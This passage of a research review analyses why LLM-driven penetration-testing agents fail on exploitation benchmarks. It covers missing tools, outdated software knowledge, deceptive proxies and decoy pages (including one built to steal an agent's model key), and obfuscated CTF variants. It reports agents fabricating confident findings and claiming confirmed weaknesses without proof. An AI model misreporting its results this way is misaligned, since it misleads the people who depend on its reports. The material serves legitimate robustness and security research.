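| Execution | It relied on commands, libraries, files or other resources that were absent | 56.4% |
| Verification | It got partway but didn't produce the required evidence | 7.9% |
| Verification | It accepted weak evidence as success | 49.8% |

Yu and colleagues use the term "environment dependency mis-modeling" for reliance on missing resources. In their example, PentestAgent with GPT-4.1 was attacking a website that ran on Drupal, a system for managing web content. It passed the target's reply directly to jq, a program that extracts values from structured data, but the shell couldn't find jq. The agent therefore never saw the reply and couldn't tell from this output whether its request had worked.

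In their example of "tool misuse", EnIGMA, also running GPT-4.1, had to read a file from a Tomcat web server. The agent installed ajpy, a Python library for one of the server's protocols, and wrote a script that called a function named AJPConnection. The library had no such function, so the script stopped with an error. Installing more software wouldn't have helped, because the agent was wrong about what the library contained. Listing the library's contents would have shown the mistake.

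The two percentages add up to 96.3%, but they overlap because a failed attempt can have several labels (4.4 on average). EnIGMA with GPT-4.1, for instance, failed 47 times. The dependency label applies to 35 of those failures and the misuse label to 26, so at least 14 must have both. The same arithmetic for every combination of agent and model gives at least 31 failures with both labels in total. Between 59% and 86% of all failures therefore involved at least one of the two causes.

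The dependency figure is also somewhat uncertain because people find this label hard to apply. The two researchers disagreed about it in a fifth of the sample. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This was the lowest score for any of the nine labels, compared with 0.73 for tool misuse. They later resolved their disagreements with a third expert.

### Errors in attempts that succeed

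A label shows that a problem occurred during a failed attempt, not that it caused the failure. Yu and colleagues labelled only failures and did not check the 69 successes for the same problems. If agents also called missing programs in half of their successful attempts, the 56.4% figure would be very weak evidence about why attempts fail.

Other work suggests that successful agents do make many such errors. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) built an agent that attacked a simulated company network, with o1 planning and GPT-4o writing the commands. On average, 35.9% of the commands in a run were invalid, yet the agent took over at least one user account in each of its six runs. It took over two accounts in the run with the highest share of invalid commands (45.7%) and one in the run with the lowest (27.5%).

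The agent could keep going despite its many mistakes because it repaired them. When a program was missing, the agent installed it. At one point it had collected data that people normally examine in a graphical program. Its environment didn't support graphical programs, so it installed jq and searched the raw data instead. An older model could therefore solve the problem of missing jq in Yu and colleagues' example by itself, at least where it was free to install software. The agent was worse at repairing mistakes when the error message was misleading, for example when a tool reported wrong login details as a network failure.

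*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares successful and failed runs, though on office tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar rates of shell errors and failed requests in both groups. The paper concludes that the agent generally recovered from individual errors and failed a task when it couldn't make progress.

Removing tools on purpose gives better evidence of whether missing tools cause failures. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked it to write a program that triggered each flaw. They then removed the command-line tools for configuring the affected parts of the kernel. Success fell from 56% to 46% with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, but rose from 47% to 50% with GPT-5.1 Codex at a lower reasoning setting. Neither change was statistically significant, and repeating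 the unchanged setup with GPT-5.1 Codex Max gave 52%.

The agents had used the tools heavily but found another way without them. In one case, the original agent built a network message incorrectly in its own code and got around the mistake by calling a tool named nft. Without nft, it had to read the kernel's source code to find and correct the mistake. Removing the debugger made even less difference. The success rate fell by one percentage point with the stronger model and didn't change with the other.

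However, Pu and colleagues told their agents that the tools were off limits, and the agents complied. Their experiment therefore measures how much worse agents perform without a tool, while Yu and colleagues' label covers agents that wrongly believed they had one. A loss of ten successes on 100 flaws is also too large to dismiss. Still, a missing tool probably hurts a capable agent's performance only a little once the agent knows it is missing. This is consistent with the remedy Yu and colleagues propose, which is for the harness to tell the agent which operating system it is on and what the main restrictions are.

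### When the agent remembers a different release

In a version mismatch, the machine runs a different release of the software from the one the model has learned to use. This is harder to notice than a missing program because the software is present and may even respond normally.

Happe and Cito found that GPT-4o commonly used an outdated option in ldapsearch, a program for querying a directory of users and computers. The model named the server with -h, although the program expected -H. The lower-case option was correct until the OpenLDAP project removed it in October 2020 (Gibson-Mount, 2020, *Quanah Gibson-Mount pushed to branch OPENLDAP_REL_ENG_2_5*), and years of manuals and forum answers still contain it. Luckily for the agent, the outdated option made the program print its help text, which contained the correct one.

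Even the version number may not be enough to determine which option works. The Red Hat bug report *ldapsearch* explains that the company maintains a patch to restore the old options on its own version of Linux. When Red Hat moved to OpenLDAP 2.6.6, the patch became incomplete, and the program rejected -h again until the company released an updated package. The same command could therefore work on one Red Hat machine and fail on another with the same OpenLDAP version.

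Models often rely on outdated knowledge in ordinary programming too. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites research in which models used outdated functions 25% to 38% of the time across eight Python libraries. In another study it cites, leading models succeeded on only 48% to 51% of tasks that required code for a particular library version. Giving a model the right documentation helps, but the model may still write the outdated code it remembers.

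The target's software can differ from what the agent remembers in the same way. Suppose that release 3 of a document system has a flaw in its import page at /admin/import. Release 4 has the same flaw, but the developers have moved the page to /tools/import. The product is invented. An agent that knows the flaw from descriptions of release 3 might proceed as follows:

1. It finds the document system on the target and recognises the product from the CVE record.
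2. It requests /admin/import.
3. The server redirects unknown addresses to the login page, so the agent receives a login form.
4. The agent infers that the import page needs a password and starts to look for one.
5. Twenty turns later it has no password and concludes that somebody has repaired the flaw.

No command failed, so searching the record for errors would find nothing. The agent should have looked at the application's menus or checked its version before relying on the address it remembered.

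A version check can mislead the agent because Linux distributors often apply a security fix to an old release without changing its main version number (backporting). *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) describes a pipeline that wrote correct exploit code for a flaw in sudo, a program that lets users run commands with higher privileges. The attack failed because Debian 11's package looked old but already contained the fix. Another flaw existed only in copies of the program curl with an optional feature, and the pipeline couldn't build those copies in its container.

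Benchmark designers try to prevent such drift. *ExploitBench* keeps the software that each target depends on at the versions available on a particular day, because a flaw may behave differently if those versions change. An agent attacking a real network has no guarantee that the target matches its knowledge of the flaw.

Yu and colleagues have no separate label for version mismatches. An agent that remembers the wrong release could receive the label for a wrong address, a faulty exploit, tool misuse or a missing dependency. Their breakdown by stage does show where such mistakes would matter. They assigned each failure to the stage with its main obstacle:

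| Stage | Failed attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and its service | 18 | 6.2% |
| Confirming the attack surface (the page or service through which the flaw is reachable) | 114 | 39.2% |
| Meeting preconditions, such as a login | 46 | 15.8% |
| Triggering the exploit | 102 | 35.1% |
| Collecting and checking the result | 11 | 3.8% |

Confirming the attack surface and triggering the exploit together account for 216 failures, or 74.2%. At these stages the agent must adapt what it knows about a flaw to the software actually running on the target. The agent in the invented example would fail while confirming the attack surface, even though it spent most of its time looking for a password.

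Not all 216 failures came from differences between releases. EnIGMA with GPT-4.1 once mistook a flaw in Zabbix, a program for monitoring networks, for one in the database tool phpMyAdmin, and searched the target for phpMyAdmin pages. Because the error was about the product, it would have happened with any release of Zabbix. EnIGMA with GPT-5.1 attacked the registration page of a Drupal site in two separate attempts. Yu and colleagues judged that address to be wrong, but don't say whether the model had remembered it from another release.

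*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found a similar gap between running exploit code and triggering the flaw. It tested three agents on 80 CVEs. The agents did well on flaws in simple libraries but consistently failed on services with several components and a login, which the paper attributes to poor adaptation to the environment. Pu and colleagues' results suggest that misunderstanding the flaw is the more common problem. They examined 13 kernel flaws that their agent never triggered in any setup. The agent failed in eight cases because it misunderstood the flaw, in three because of the environment, such as a difference in the kernel's configuration, and in two because it couldn't achieve the precise timing required.

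### When a person runs the commands

The dependency error was far less common in PentestGPT's failures than in those of the two agents that run their own commands.

| Agent | Who runs the commands | Model | Relied on something absent | Misused a tool | Couldn't build a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | A person | GPT-4.1 | 26.8% | 26.8% | 62.5% |
| PentestGPT | A person | GPT-5.1 | 28.9% | 44.4% | 62.2% |
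| PentestAgent | The agent | GPT-4.1 | 79.6% | 37.0% | 88.9% |
| PentestAgent | The agent | GPT-5.1 | 61.0% | 29.3% | 92.7% |
| EnIGMA | The agent | GPT-4.1 | 74.5% | 55.3% | 91.5% |
| EnIGMA | The agent | GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 47.9% | 89.6% |

An obvious interpretation is that people work around small obstacles in their environment without noticing. A person asked to open a page and find a version number uses whatever browser is at hand and never has to wonder whether a program exists. An agent given the same task must choose a program, and it may choose one that isn't installed.

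Yu and colleagues' operator was supposed only to run what PentestGPT proposed and return the output, but even a strict rule leaves some work to the person. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) used the same older design under a similar rule in *Big Enough to Break Out*. Their operator described graphical screens to the model in words, and could stop a command early if its output showed that it kept failing, then tell the model why. An autonomous agent's harness would have to do both jobs.

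The rules on human help also differ between studies. *AutoPentest* describes PentestGPT's user as someone who also suggests steps and points out relevant results. *APT-Agent* (2026) limits human help to make the comparison fair, and counts a PentestGPT run as a failure if it needs more than three interventions. Under this rule, PentestGPT succeeded in 18.57% of runs, compared with 84.29% for the paper's own autonomous agent.

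The number of commands could also explain much of the gap. An autonomous agent can easily run more commands than someone who has to type or paste each one, and Yu and colleagues apply a label once per attempt, however often the error occurs. If 2% of all commands called something that isn't there, an attempt with 15 commands would contain at least one such error 26% of the time, and an attempt with 60 commands 70% of the time. These invented figures are close to the observed ones, even though they assume the same error rate per command for people and agents.

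The installed software may differ as well. PentestAgent is available in a basic container with a few network tools and a Kali version with many more, and an agent in the basic one would find more programs missing. The three agents also plan and remember differently. And the comparison covers only failures, so each agent's percentages come from a different mix of tasks.

PentestGPT solved fewer tasks than the autonomous agents with both models, which suggests that dependency errors were not the main thing holding those agents back. It also misused tools in 44.4% of its failures with GPT-5.1, more often than PentestAgent did with either model. Having a person run the commands as written doesn't prevent this misuse, because the wrong options produce the same error either way.

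Human help can greatly improve results when it goes beyond running commands. In *AutoPenBench* (2024), an agent with human assistance solved 64% of the tasks, while an autonomous one solved 21%. On tasks with real CVEs, the figures were 73% and 9%. The assistance included splitting each task into smaller ones, so much of the gain probably came from better planning.

On this evidence, a person in the loop probably hides some missing dependencies, but it isn't clear that this leads to more successful attacks. A better test would have a person type PentestAgent's exact commands into the same container the agent uses. Any remaining difference would then come from the person.

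### A newer model in the same harness

Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 helped some agents much more than others. PentestAgent solved 50% of tasks within three attempts, up from 25%. That is a gain of only five tasks, but its successful attempts also rose from 6 to 19 out of 60, and its failures with a dependency error fell from 43 to 25. Since the harness stayed the same, GPT-4.1 must have caused much of PentestAgent's earlier difficulty.

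The newer model also seems to have made PentestAgent better at responding to errors. The share of its failures in which it repeated an action that had already failed fell from 75.9% to 39.0%. An agent that tries something else after a "not found" message can recover from many wrong assumptions about its environment. With both models, PentestAgent had trouble building a working exploit in about nine in ten of its failures.

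EnIGMA solved 45% of the tasks with each model. With GPT-4.1, it had the highest success rate of the three agents, which Yu and colleagues think may be due to its convenient tools. With GPT-5.1, PentestAgent had a higher success rate, although its interface is much simpler. The milestone averages in the first table count each success as 100%. In failed attempts alone, EnIGMA reached about 29% of the milestones, while the other two agents reached about 40%.

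Yu and colleagues suggest that EnIGMA tends to commit to a wrong attack surface and then keep refining its attack there. It drifted into side tasks in 87.5% of its failures with GPT-5.1, compared with 22.0% for PentestAgent. In one attempt with GPT-4.1, it later repeated a command even though its editor had displayed a message that the change had failed and the same command should not be repeated. A more capable model apparently can't correct this tendency without changes to the harness, although 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small improvement.

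Both models and all three harnesses are well behind those of late 2026, so the success rates in this experiment are a poor guide to what current agents can do. PentestGPT now runs without a person by default and drives the programming agents Claude Code or Codex, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026). Lovelace and colleagues tested a recent autonomous version with Claude Opus 4.8 on three public practice machines, and it broke into all three. The older version, with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and a person running the commands, broke into only one.

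Lovelace and colleagues can't say how much of that improvement came from the model, because the harness, the memory design and the person's role all changed with it. The machines also have public solutions that the models may have seen in training. In the stalled attempts by the older version that the researchers could review, the agent had the evidence it needed to continue but never turned it into a specific plan of attack.

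## Tests in which tool output is unexpected or misleading

A command's output can mislead an agent even when the command runs as intended. The output may be correct but so long or oddly formatted that the agent misses the important part. It may be an error message with several possible causes. Or it may be false because someone altered it before it reached the agent.

| Output | Example | What a careful operator does next | What agents tend to do |
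|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long or oddly formatted | A list of 120 settings, one of which is a password | Saves the whole list and searches it | Summarize it and work from the summary |
| An ambiguous error | "File not found" | Runs a quick check that rules out some causes | Guess at a cause, or go back to the same tool |
| False | A successful login looks like a failed one | Looks for evidence from another source | Try variations of the same request |

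An agent fooled by a good forgery may have reasoned correctly from bad evidence, so its failure is harder to identify as brittleness than a plain mistake, such as overlooking a password in its own output.

### A flag lost in a summary

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attack Path*, compared their own agent with five others on web CTF challenges, then read the failure logs of VulnBot, the best of the five. VulnBot divides a penetration test among several language-model agents that share plain-text notes. In one recurring failure, the flag appeared in the middle of a long output, for instance among the environment variables of a machine managed by Kubernetes. Environment variables are named settings that programs can read, and Kubernetes, which manages containers, adds many automatically. When the model summarized the output, it left out the flag and recorded only that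 it had collected environment-variable information.

Suppose 119 of the list's 120 lines give the addresses of internal services and one contains the flag. "Addresses of internal services" is a good summary by the usual standard, since it covers all but one line, but it leaves out the flag because the flag resembles nothing else on the list. The model that plans the next step reads only the summary, so it has no reason to look at the list again. Cutting the output at a fixed length can also lose the flag, but a note that 20 lines are missing at least alerts the model to the gap.

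The summarizing model often can't predict which details will matter. A password may seem useless until the agent finds a login page twenty turns later. A careful operator therefore keeps the full output, as EnIGMA's simple summarizer does, and searches it when new questions come up.

In a CTF challenge, the harness could prevent this failure by searching every output for the flag's format before the model summarizes it, which would make the failure a tooling gap. Passwords on a real network have no common format, so the same fix would miss most of them. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the failure to attention dilution, the tendency of language models to neglect details in long texts. They didn't test this by showing the same model the raw list without asking for a summary.

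Wang and colleagues' own agent, Intentest, stores confirmed facts in a database outside the model's text. It solved 88.2% of the challenges, while VulnBot solved 44.1%. But the database only preserves facts that the model has recognised, so it would not store a flag that the model overlooked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two agents also differ in their planning and tools. The percentages imply 34 challenges and 19 failures by VulnBot, but the paper doesn't say how many of those failures involved an overlooked flag.

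On long tasks, VulnBot treated flags it had already found as unconfirmed and checked them again. At other times, it reported success after only working out how an attack might go. A program that checks submitted flags would show whether a flag was correct and whether the attack had succeeded.

### Errors with several possible causes

The right response to an error depends on what caused it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of error. After a temporary failure, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call. If the message names a faulty value, the agent should correct that value. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Errors of the fourth kind are ambiguous. For example, a "file not found" error may mean that the agent has the wrong path, needs a different command or should report that the file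 doesn't exist.

Models can mishandle even the clear cases. When Woo and colleagues left a temporary error in a tool's output, five of the six open models they tested repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. The six models had 7 to 35 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size). The researchers then wrote software that detects a failed call and adds a message with appropriate advice. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. These models are much weaker than the leading ones. More importantly, the software adds no message to ambiguous errors, because no single piece of advice would be right for all of them.

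Agents find a lack of output even harder to interpret. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested agents on honeypots, which are decoy services that record what attackers do. Some of the honeypots imitated industrial equipment, which accepts any connection but replies only to requests in its own protocol. PentestGPT tended to connect with general-purpose tools such as netcat, got no reply and kept trying. It reached no verdict on 511 of 1,008 honeypots, and on another 115 it reported findings about a service it had never properly contacted.

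A careful operator would look up which protocol normally uses that port and find a program that speaks it. Cordeiro and colleagues' own agent, Rouxii, came with such programs. Running the same three models, it reached a verdict on all 1,008. The stalls were therefore mostly due to missing tools, although many of Rouxii's verdicts were wrong.

General-purpose agents also invent findings. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested them with realistic faults, including denied permissions, truncated query results and locked databases. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, and gave a confident, made-up answer in 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault.

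### ATOBench and altered replies from the target

False output usually comes without an error message, which makes it much easier to miss. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and introduced one fault per run. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no introduced fault, partly because the test environments produce real errors. Some wrong values may have been impossible to detect, such as a price that is 30% too high when the agent has no other price to compare it with.

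Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ATOBench*, studied hacking agents whose target returns false information on purpose. The target was Juice Shop, a practice web shop with many known weaknesses. All traffic went through a proxy, a program that relays messages between the agent and the shop. The proxy passed on every request unchanged, so the attacks really worked, but in half of the runs it rewrote some of the replies. There were three alterations:

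- Database attack: some of the shop's forms let a visitor's text run as a database command. The proxy made successful attacks of certain common forms look like failed logins or empty search results, and it did this every time.
- Shopping basket: a customer can open other customers' baskets. The first two times an agent did so, the proxy showed the agent's own basket, with nothing in it.
- Login token: the shop gives each customer a token as proof of login and carelessly includes a scrambled copy of the password. The proxy removed this copy, but only from the first token.

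Five models each completed 15 pairs of runs for each of three alterations, for a total of 225 pairs, or 450 runs. In each pair, one run used the original replies and the other used altered ones. All five models ran in Claude Code with the same instructions. A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained evidence of the weakness, reported the weakness as confirmed and had support for that claim in its trajectory.

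| Model | Database attack, original / altered | Shopping basket, original / altered | Login token, original / altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9 / 0 | 8 / 8 | 15 / 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 9 / 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 / 0 | 5 / 4 | 11 / 3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 4 / 0 | 9 / 8 | 13 / 10 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4 / 0 | 10 / 6 | 15 / 8 |
| All, of 75 | 33 (44.0%) / 0 (0%) | 34 (45.3%) / 30 (40.0%) | 63 (84.0%) / 44 (58.7%) |

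When the proxy hid their successes, the agents took a median of 14 more actions on the database attack than in the matching run and repeated themselves 9 more times. In 19 of the 75 altered runs, they tried a substantially different request, another vulnerable page or an independent check, but none of these attempts produced the missing proof. Doubling Kimi-K2.6's time in a separate set of 18 pairs didn't help either. The model confirmed a database weakness in 16 of the original runs and in none of the altered ones.

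The experiment doesn't show whether agents handle this kind of evidence especially badly, because it can't separate the kind of evidence from how long the deception lasted. The proxy falsified the database replies throughout the run but altered only one token and two basket readings. Chen and colleagues had confirmed beforehand that an unusually written version of the attack would get past the proxy, so success was possible. Still, an agent that sees repeated failed logins has little reason to report a weakness.

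The basket alteration is a fairer test of careful reading because the false reply contradicts the request. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max asked for another customer's basket and at first called the result critical. It then noticed that the basket was its own, tried a third customer's and found the weakness. In 39 of the 75 altered runs, agents used the basket ownership information in a further test. They recovered direct evidence in 25 of those runs and ended with a supported report in 22. The overall drop from 34 successes to 30 is small enough to be chance.

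An agent can also claim more than its evidence supports. In an altered database run, Qwen3.7-Max took 85 actions, compared with 63 in the matching original run, and then presented the result of a wildcard search as proof of a database weakness. The shop did have such a weakness, but the agent hadn't demonstrated it.

### AgentLSD and misleading additions

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) added false leads to web pages. Unlike ATOBench, which hides evidence of a real weakness, it left that evidence in place, and the original solution still worked. The researchers wrote 11 new challenges and didn't publish them until after the tests, so no model could have memorised the answers.

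Six models attempted the original challenges in 605 trials: GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B, Mistral Small 4, Gemma-4 31B, Qwen3-Coder-Next and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. With the standard prompt, they solved 41%. The researchers then ran 3,061 trials with one of 14 traps on the page. Gemma, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS faced all 14, while GPT-5 faced only the five most damaging to save money. Each trap did one of five things: direct the agent to a fake goal such as an administrator's page, advertise tempting but useless files, make a wrong hint look official, make a false result look confirmed, or create pointless extra work.

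The published comparison covers the five challenges that the models solved most often. The most consistent effect was wasted effort. Agents that still found the flag typically needed 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). On one easy database challenge that Gemma normally solved in about 10 turns, a false error page added 39 turns, although Gemma still solved it in all five trials.

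The effect on success varied much more. Gemma lost almost nothing, while GPT-OSS typically lost between half and two-thirds of its successes to fake goals and tempting files. DeepSeek was in between, and GPT-5 lost some successes too. Golinelli and colleagues also recorded when an agent requested a decoy page:

| Model | Trap runs in which it followed a decoy | Solved after following one | Solved without following one | Median steps spent on decoys |
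|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% | About 4 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% | About 4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% | About 14 |

DeepSeek followed decoys most often but did not solve fewer challenges as a result. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on abandoning a decoy than on avoiding it. The table supports this, but not conclusively. An agent that is already stuck may be more likely to try a decoy, so some of GPT-OSS's failures after following one would probably have happened anyway.

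The study also has no control with harmless text of similar length, so some of the extra effort might come from a more cluttered page. With five trials per combination and no significance tests, small differences between traps mean little.

### Whether being deceived counts as brittleness

Deception changes the agent's surroundings and also requires the extra skill of judging whether its evidence is genuine. A failure under deception is therefore good evidence of brittleness only if the agent had a realistic way to discover the truth.

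Neither study has a human baseline, though results from professional testers could show what performance is realistic. In ATOBench, a human security expert checked the labels on the agents' reports but didn't attempt the tasks. Golinelli and colleagues argue that a person or an agent could reject their false hints by testing them, but they didn't try this with people.

Deception has affected people in other experiments. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one with 130 professional attackers, in which decoys combined with a warning about deception slowed participants even when they couldn't identify the decoys. In another, a questionnaire with 47 participants, deception reduced the chance of identifying a real security risk by about 22%. These experiments used very different tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how many people would miss the hidden database weakness in Juice Shop. For a proper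 comparison, human testers would need the same altered shop and the same 40 minutes that the agents had.

Without a human baseline, other models' results can partly serve as a comparison. Gemma, using the same tools as GPT-OSS, solved nearly as many AgentLSD challenges with traps as without. The pages must have contained enough information to get past the traps, so GPT-OSS's losses look like real brittleness. ATOBench's database results don't allow this comparison because every model failed.

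Stronger models also do well when the real weakness stays visible. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested eight hacking agents, each with two models, on a web application that had a real weakness and a separate decoy page whose replies adapted to what the agent did. The agents exploited the real weakness in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) without the decoy and 38 of 48 (79.2%) with it. Two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, both running DeepSeek models, accounted for six of the eight lost successes. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost only one success between them across three agents. Three runs per combination is very few, but the adaptive decoy didn't stop most of these attacks.

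GPT-5.5's drop from 11 to 3 on ATOBench's login tokens is harder to classify. The agent only had to log in again and inspect the new token. But the first token worked normally and showed no sign that anything was missing, so a person might easily have moved on too.

### Cross-checks and remedies

Neither ATOBench nor AgentLSD reports how often agents repeated a check with a second tool. In ATOBench, switching tools alone would have helped little because every program reached the shop through the same proxy. The agent needed a different source of evidence, such as another customer's basket or a new login.

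There is little evidence that general advice to be careful helps. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each tool result, but the model didn't detect more faults. Chen and colleagues told their agents in every run to treat replies as untrusted and look for corroboration, so their results can't show whether the advice helped. The advice clearly wasn't enough to overcome the database alteration. The error messages that Woo and colleagues added didn't measurably improve results on Kraishan's tasks either.

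Specific knowledge helped far more. Cordeiro and colleagues gave Rouxii a description of the signs that give honeypots away and a rule for interpreting them. Correct identification rose from 19% to 97% across three open models, and false alarms on a real remote-login service fell from 7 to 1 out of 142. The evidence had already been in the output, but the models hadn't recognised what it meant. However, the description covered the same honeypots that appeared in the test, so the result doesn't show that the agent would recognise an unfamiliar one. The test also included no real industrial equipment, so an agent that distrusted every industrial device would have scored just as well on that part.

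In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a second language model compared the agent's claims with the tools' structured output and told the agent to correct its mistakes, which increased correct recoveries and reduced fabrication. This kind of checker should work well against invented findings, but if it reads the same falsified tool reply as the agent, it may miss the resulting errors.

Golinelli and colleagues propose that agents require independent evidence before accepting a success or changing their goal, and that they stop pursuing leads that repeatedly produce nothing. They haven't tested either rule. Their challenges included a trusted flag checker, which kept fake flags from counting as successes but didn't stop agents from wasting turns on them.

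Some protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. AgentTrap's decoy was designed to get agents to hand over the private key they used to access their language model. It succeeded in 9 of 48 runs, but never with Strix, an agent that runs its attack tools in a sandbox with no access to the key.

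## The same challenges with altered code, names and settings

AgentLSD left each weakness in place and added false leads to deceive the agent. Other researchers also keep the weakness and its solution, but they change details that shouldn't matter, such as the names in the code or the port a service uses. An agent that understands the weakness should solve both versions about equally often, so a lower success rate on the altered version suggests that the agent relied on familiar details. This is the most direct way to test how much benchmark success depends on those details.

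A lower score on the altered challenge doesn't prove that an agent is brittle, because the alteration may have made the challenge harder, and an agent that succeeded once may fail the second time by chance. A convincing experiment also needs repeat runs of the unaltered challenge to measure how much results vary without any changes.

### Sixteen Python challenges in 24 versions

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built Evolve-CTF, a tool that turns one Python challenge into a family of 24 by rewriting the program without changing what it does. In most of the challenges they used, the agent has to modify the program and run it to get the flag, for example by removing a password check. In three, it has to reverse an encryption instead. The examples below start from an invented program that contains the line `total = price + tax`.

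| Change | What the tool does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Replaces the names of variables, functions and classes | `queueNode = bufferKey + fenster` |
| Loops | Adds loops that never run | `for i in range(4, 4): price = i` |
| Conditionals | Mostly adds branches whose condition is always false | `if len("tax") > 5: tax = 0` |
| Functions | Adds functions that the program doesn't need | `def total_cost(price): return price - 1` |
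| Comments | Adds irrelevant or meaningless comments | `# sort the customers by age` |
| Combination | Makes all four kinds of insertion, with fewer of each | All four lines above, scattered through the program |
| Obfuscation | Renames everything, encrypts text and compresses the program | A block of unreadable characters that unpacks itself and runs |

The real insertions are harder to dismiss than these. Their conditions can be so complicated that a reader has to analyse them to see they are false, and the dead code can reuse the challenge's variable names. Evolve-CTF can change the names in the original code and then obfuscate the result, which gives 24 versions including the original. It runs the known solution on each one to confirm that the challenge can still be solved.

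Honarvar and colleagues chose two challenges from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF. They picked only challenges that earlier models solved reliably, because altering ones that agents already failed would have taught them little. They tested nine models released between June and December 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Four of the models ran at both a default and a high reasoning setting, which made 13 configurations. Each agent had a shell and Python, and attempted every version five times with a limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt. Each percentage below is therefore based on 1,040 attempts.

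| Inserted code | Original names | Renamed first | Original names, then obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 28.4% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 28.8% |
| Conditionals | 95.1% | 91.0% | 22.9% |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 24.4% |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 24.6% |
| Combination | 64.0% | 55.7% | 24.7% |

Renaming alone lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and most single insertions lowered it by little more. The combination had a much larger effect. If each of the four insertions had independently removed its usual share of successes, about 82% would have remained instead of 64%. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the tool keeps the combined versions about as long as those with a single kind of insertion.

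Names seem to matter more when the code is cluttered. Renaming lowered performance by 0.7 points in the original programs, but by 7.3 points in programs with added loops and 8.3 in those with the combination. Sensible names probably help an agent tell the real code from the clutter, as they would help a person.

The high reasoning setting made little difference. It helped GPT-5.1 somewhat, slightly hurt Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 Max, and barely affected Kimi K2.

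### Brittle agents or harder challenges

The altered programs do what the originals did, so the same attack works on all of them, but finding it can take much more effort. Obfuscation in particular adds a separate task, since the agent must unpack the program before it can read it. People use obfuscators because they slow human readers down. The fall from 98% to 28% therefore doesn't meet the definition of a generalization limit, which requires that the skill stay the same.

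The average understates how hard the obfuscated versions were. In three of the 16 challenges, the agent only has to run the program it is given, and scrambling the code doesn't make that harder. If agents solved those three every time, they solved only about 12% of the other 13 after obfuscation.

Two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at an obfuscated Cybench challenge show how small the difference between success and failure could be. In both, the model soon recognised that the code was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it. One script worked, and the model then solved the challenge fairly easily. The other contained a syntax error, and the model tried several worse ideas before it wrote a correct script. By then it had used most of its tokens.

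The combined insertions are harder to classify because they require more searching but no new skill. The agents made 8,776 tool calls on these versions, compared with 4,440 on the originals, and used the text-search program grep 1,786 times, up from at most 26. They usually ran out of tokens while working through the insertions and were rarely misled by them. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the token limit and only 1.1% from submitting three wrong flags.

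Testing with a larger token budget would be an easy way to investigate the drop. If agents with a million tokens solved the combined versions almost as often as the originals, the extra work would explain most of it. Honarvar and colleagues accept that some failed runs might succeed with more tokens, but they didn't try this because of the cost. They also have no results from people, who would presumably need longer too.

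Another useful comparison would apply the same insertions to unpublished challenges. If agents lost as many successes on those as on the public ones, familiarity with the public challenges would be an unlikely cause of the drop. Part of the drop might also come from a missing tool. Python includes a module that lists the lines a program runs, and most of the inserted code never runs, so a harness that gave the agent this list could help it skip much of that code.

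Renaming is the fairest of these tests because it adds no code to read, and the agents passed it. This is good evidence that they didn't depend on recognising particular names, at least in easy challenges. But their success rate on the originals was close to 100%, so the challenges may have been too easy to reveal a small disadvantage.

### New titles and a missing control

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested models on harder challenges, in reverse engineering, and found larger drops. They left each challenge's program alone and either renamed the challenge or paraphrased its description. Three models attempted the altered versions of challenges they had already solved, from picoCTF (the source of InterCode-CTF) and NYU CTF Bench. The table gives the share they solved again.

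| Model | picoCTF, new name | picoCTF, new description | NYU CTF Bench, new name | NYU CTF Bench, new description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

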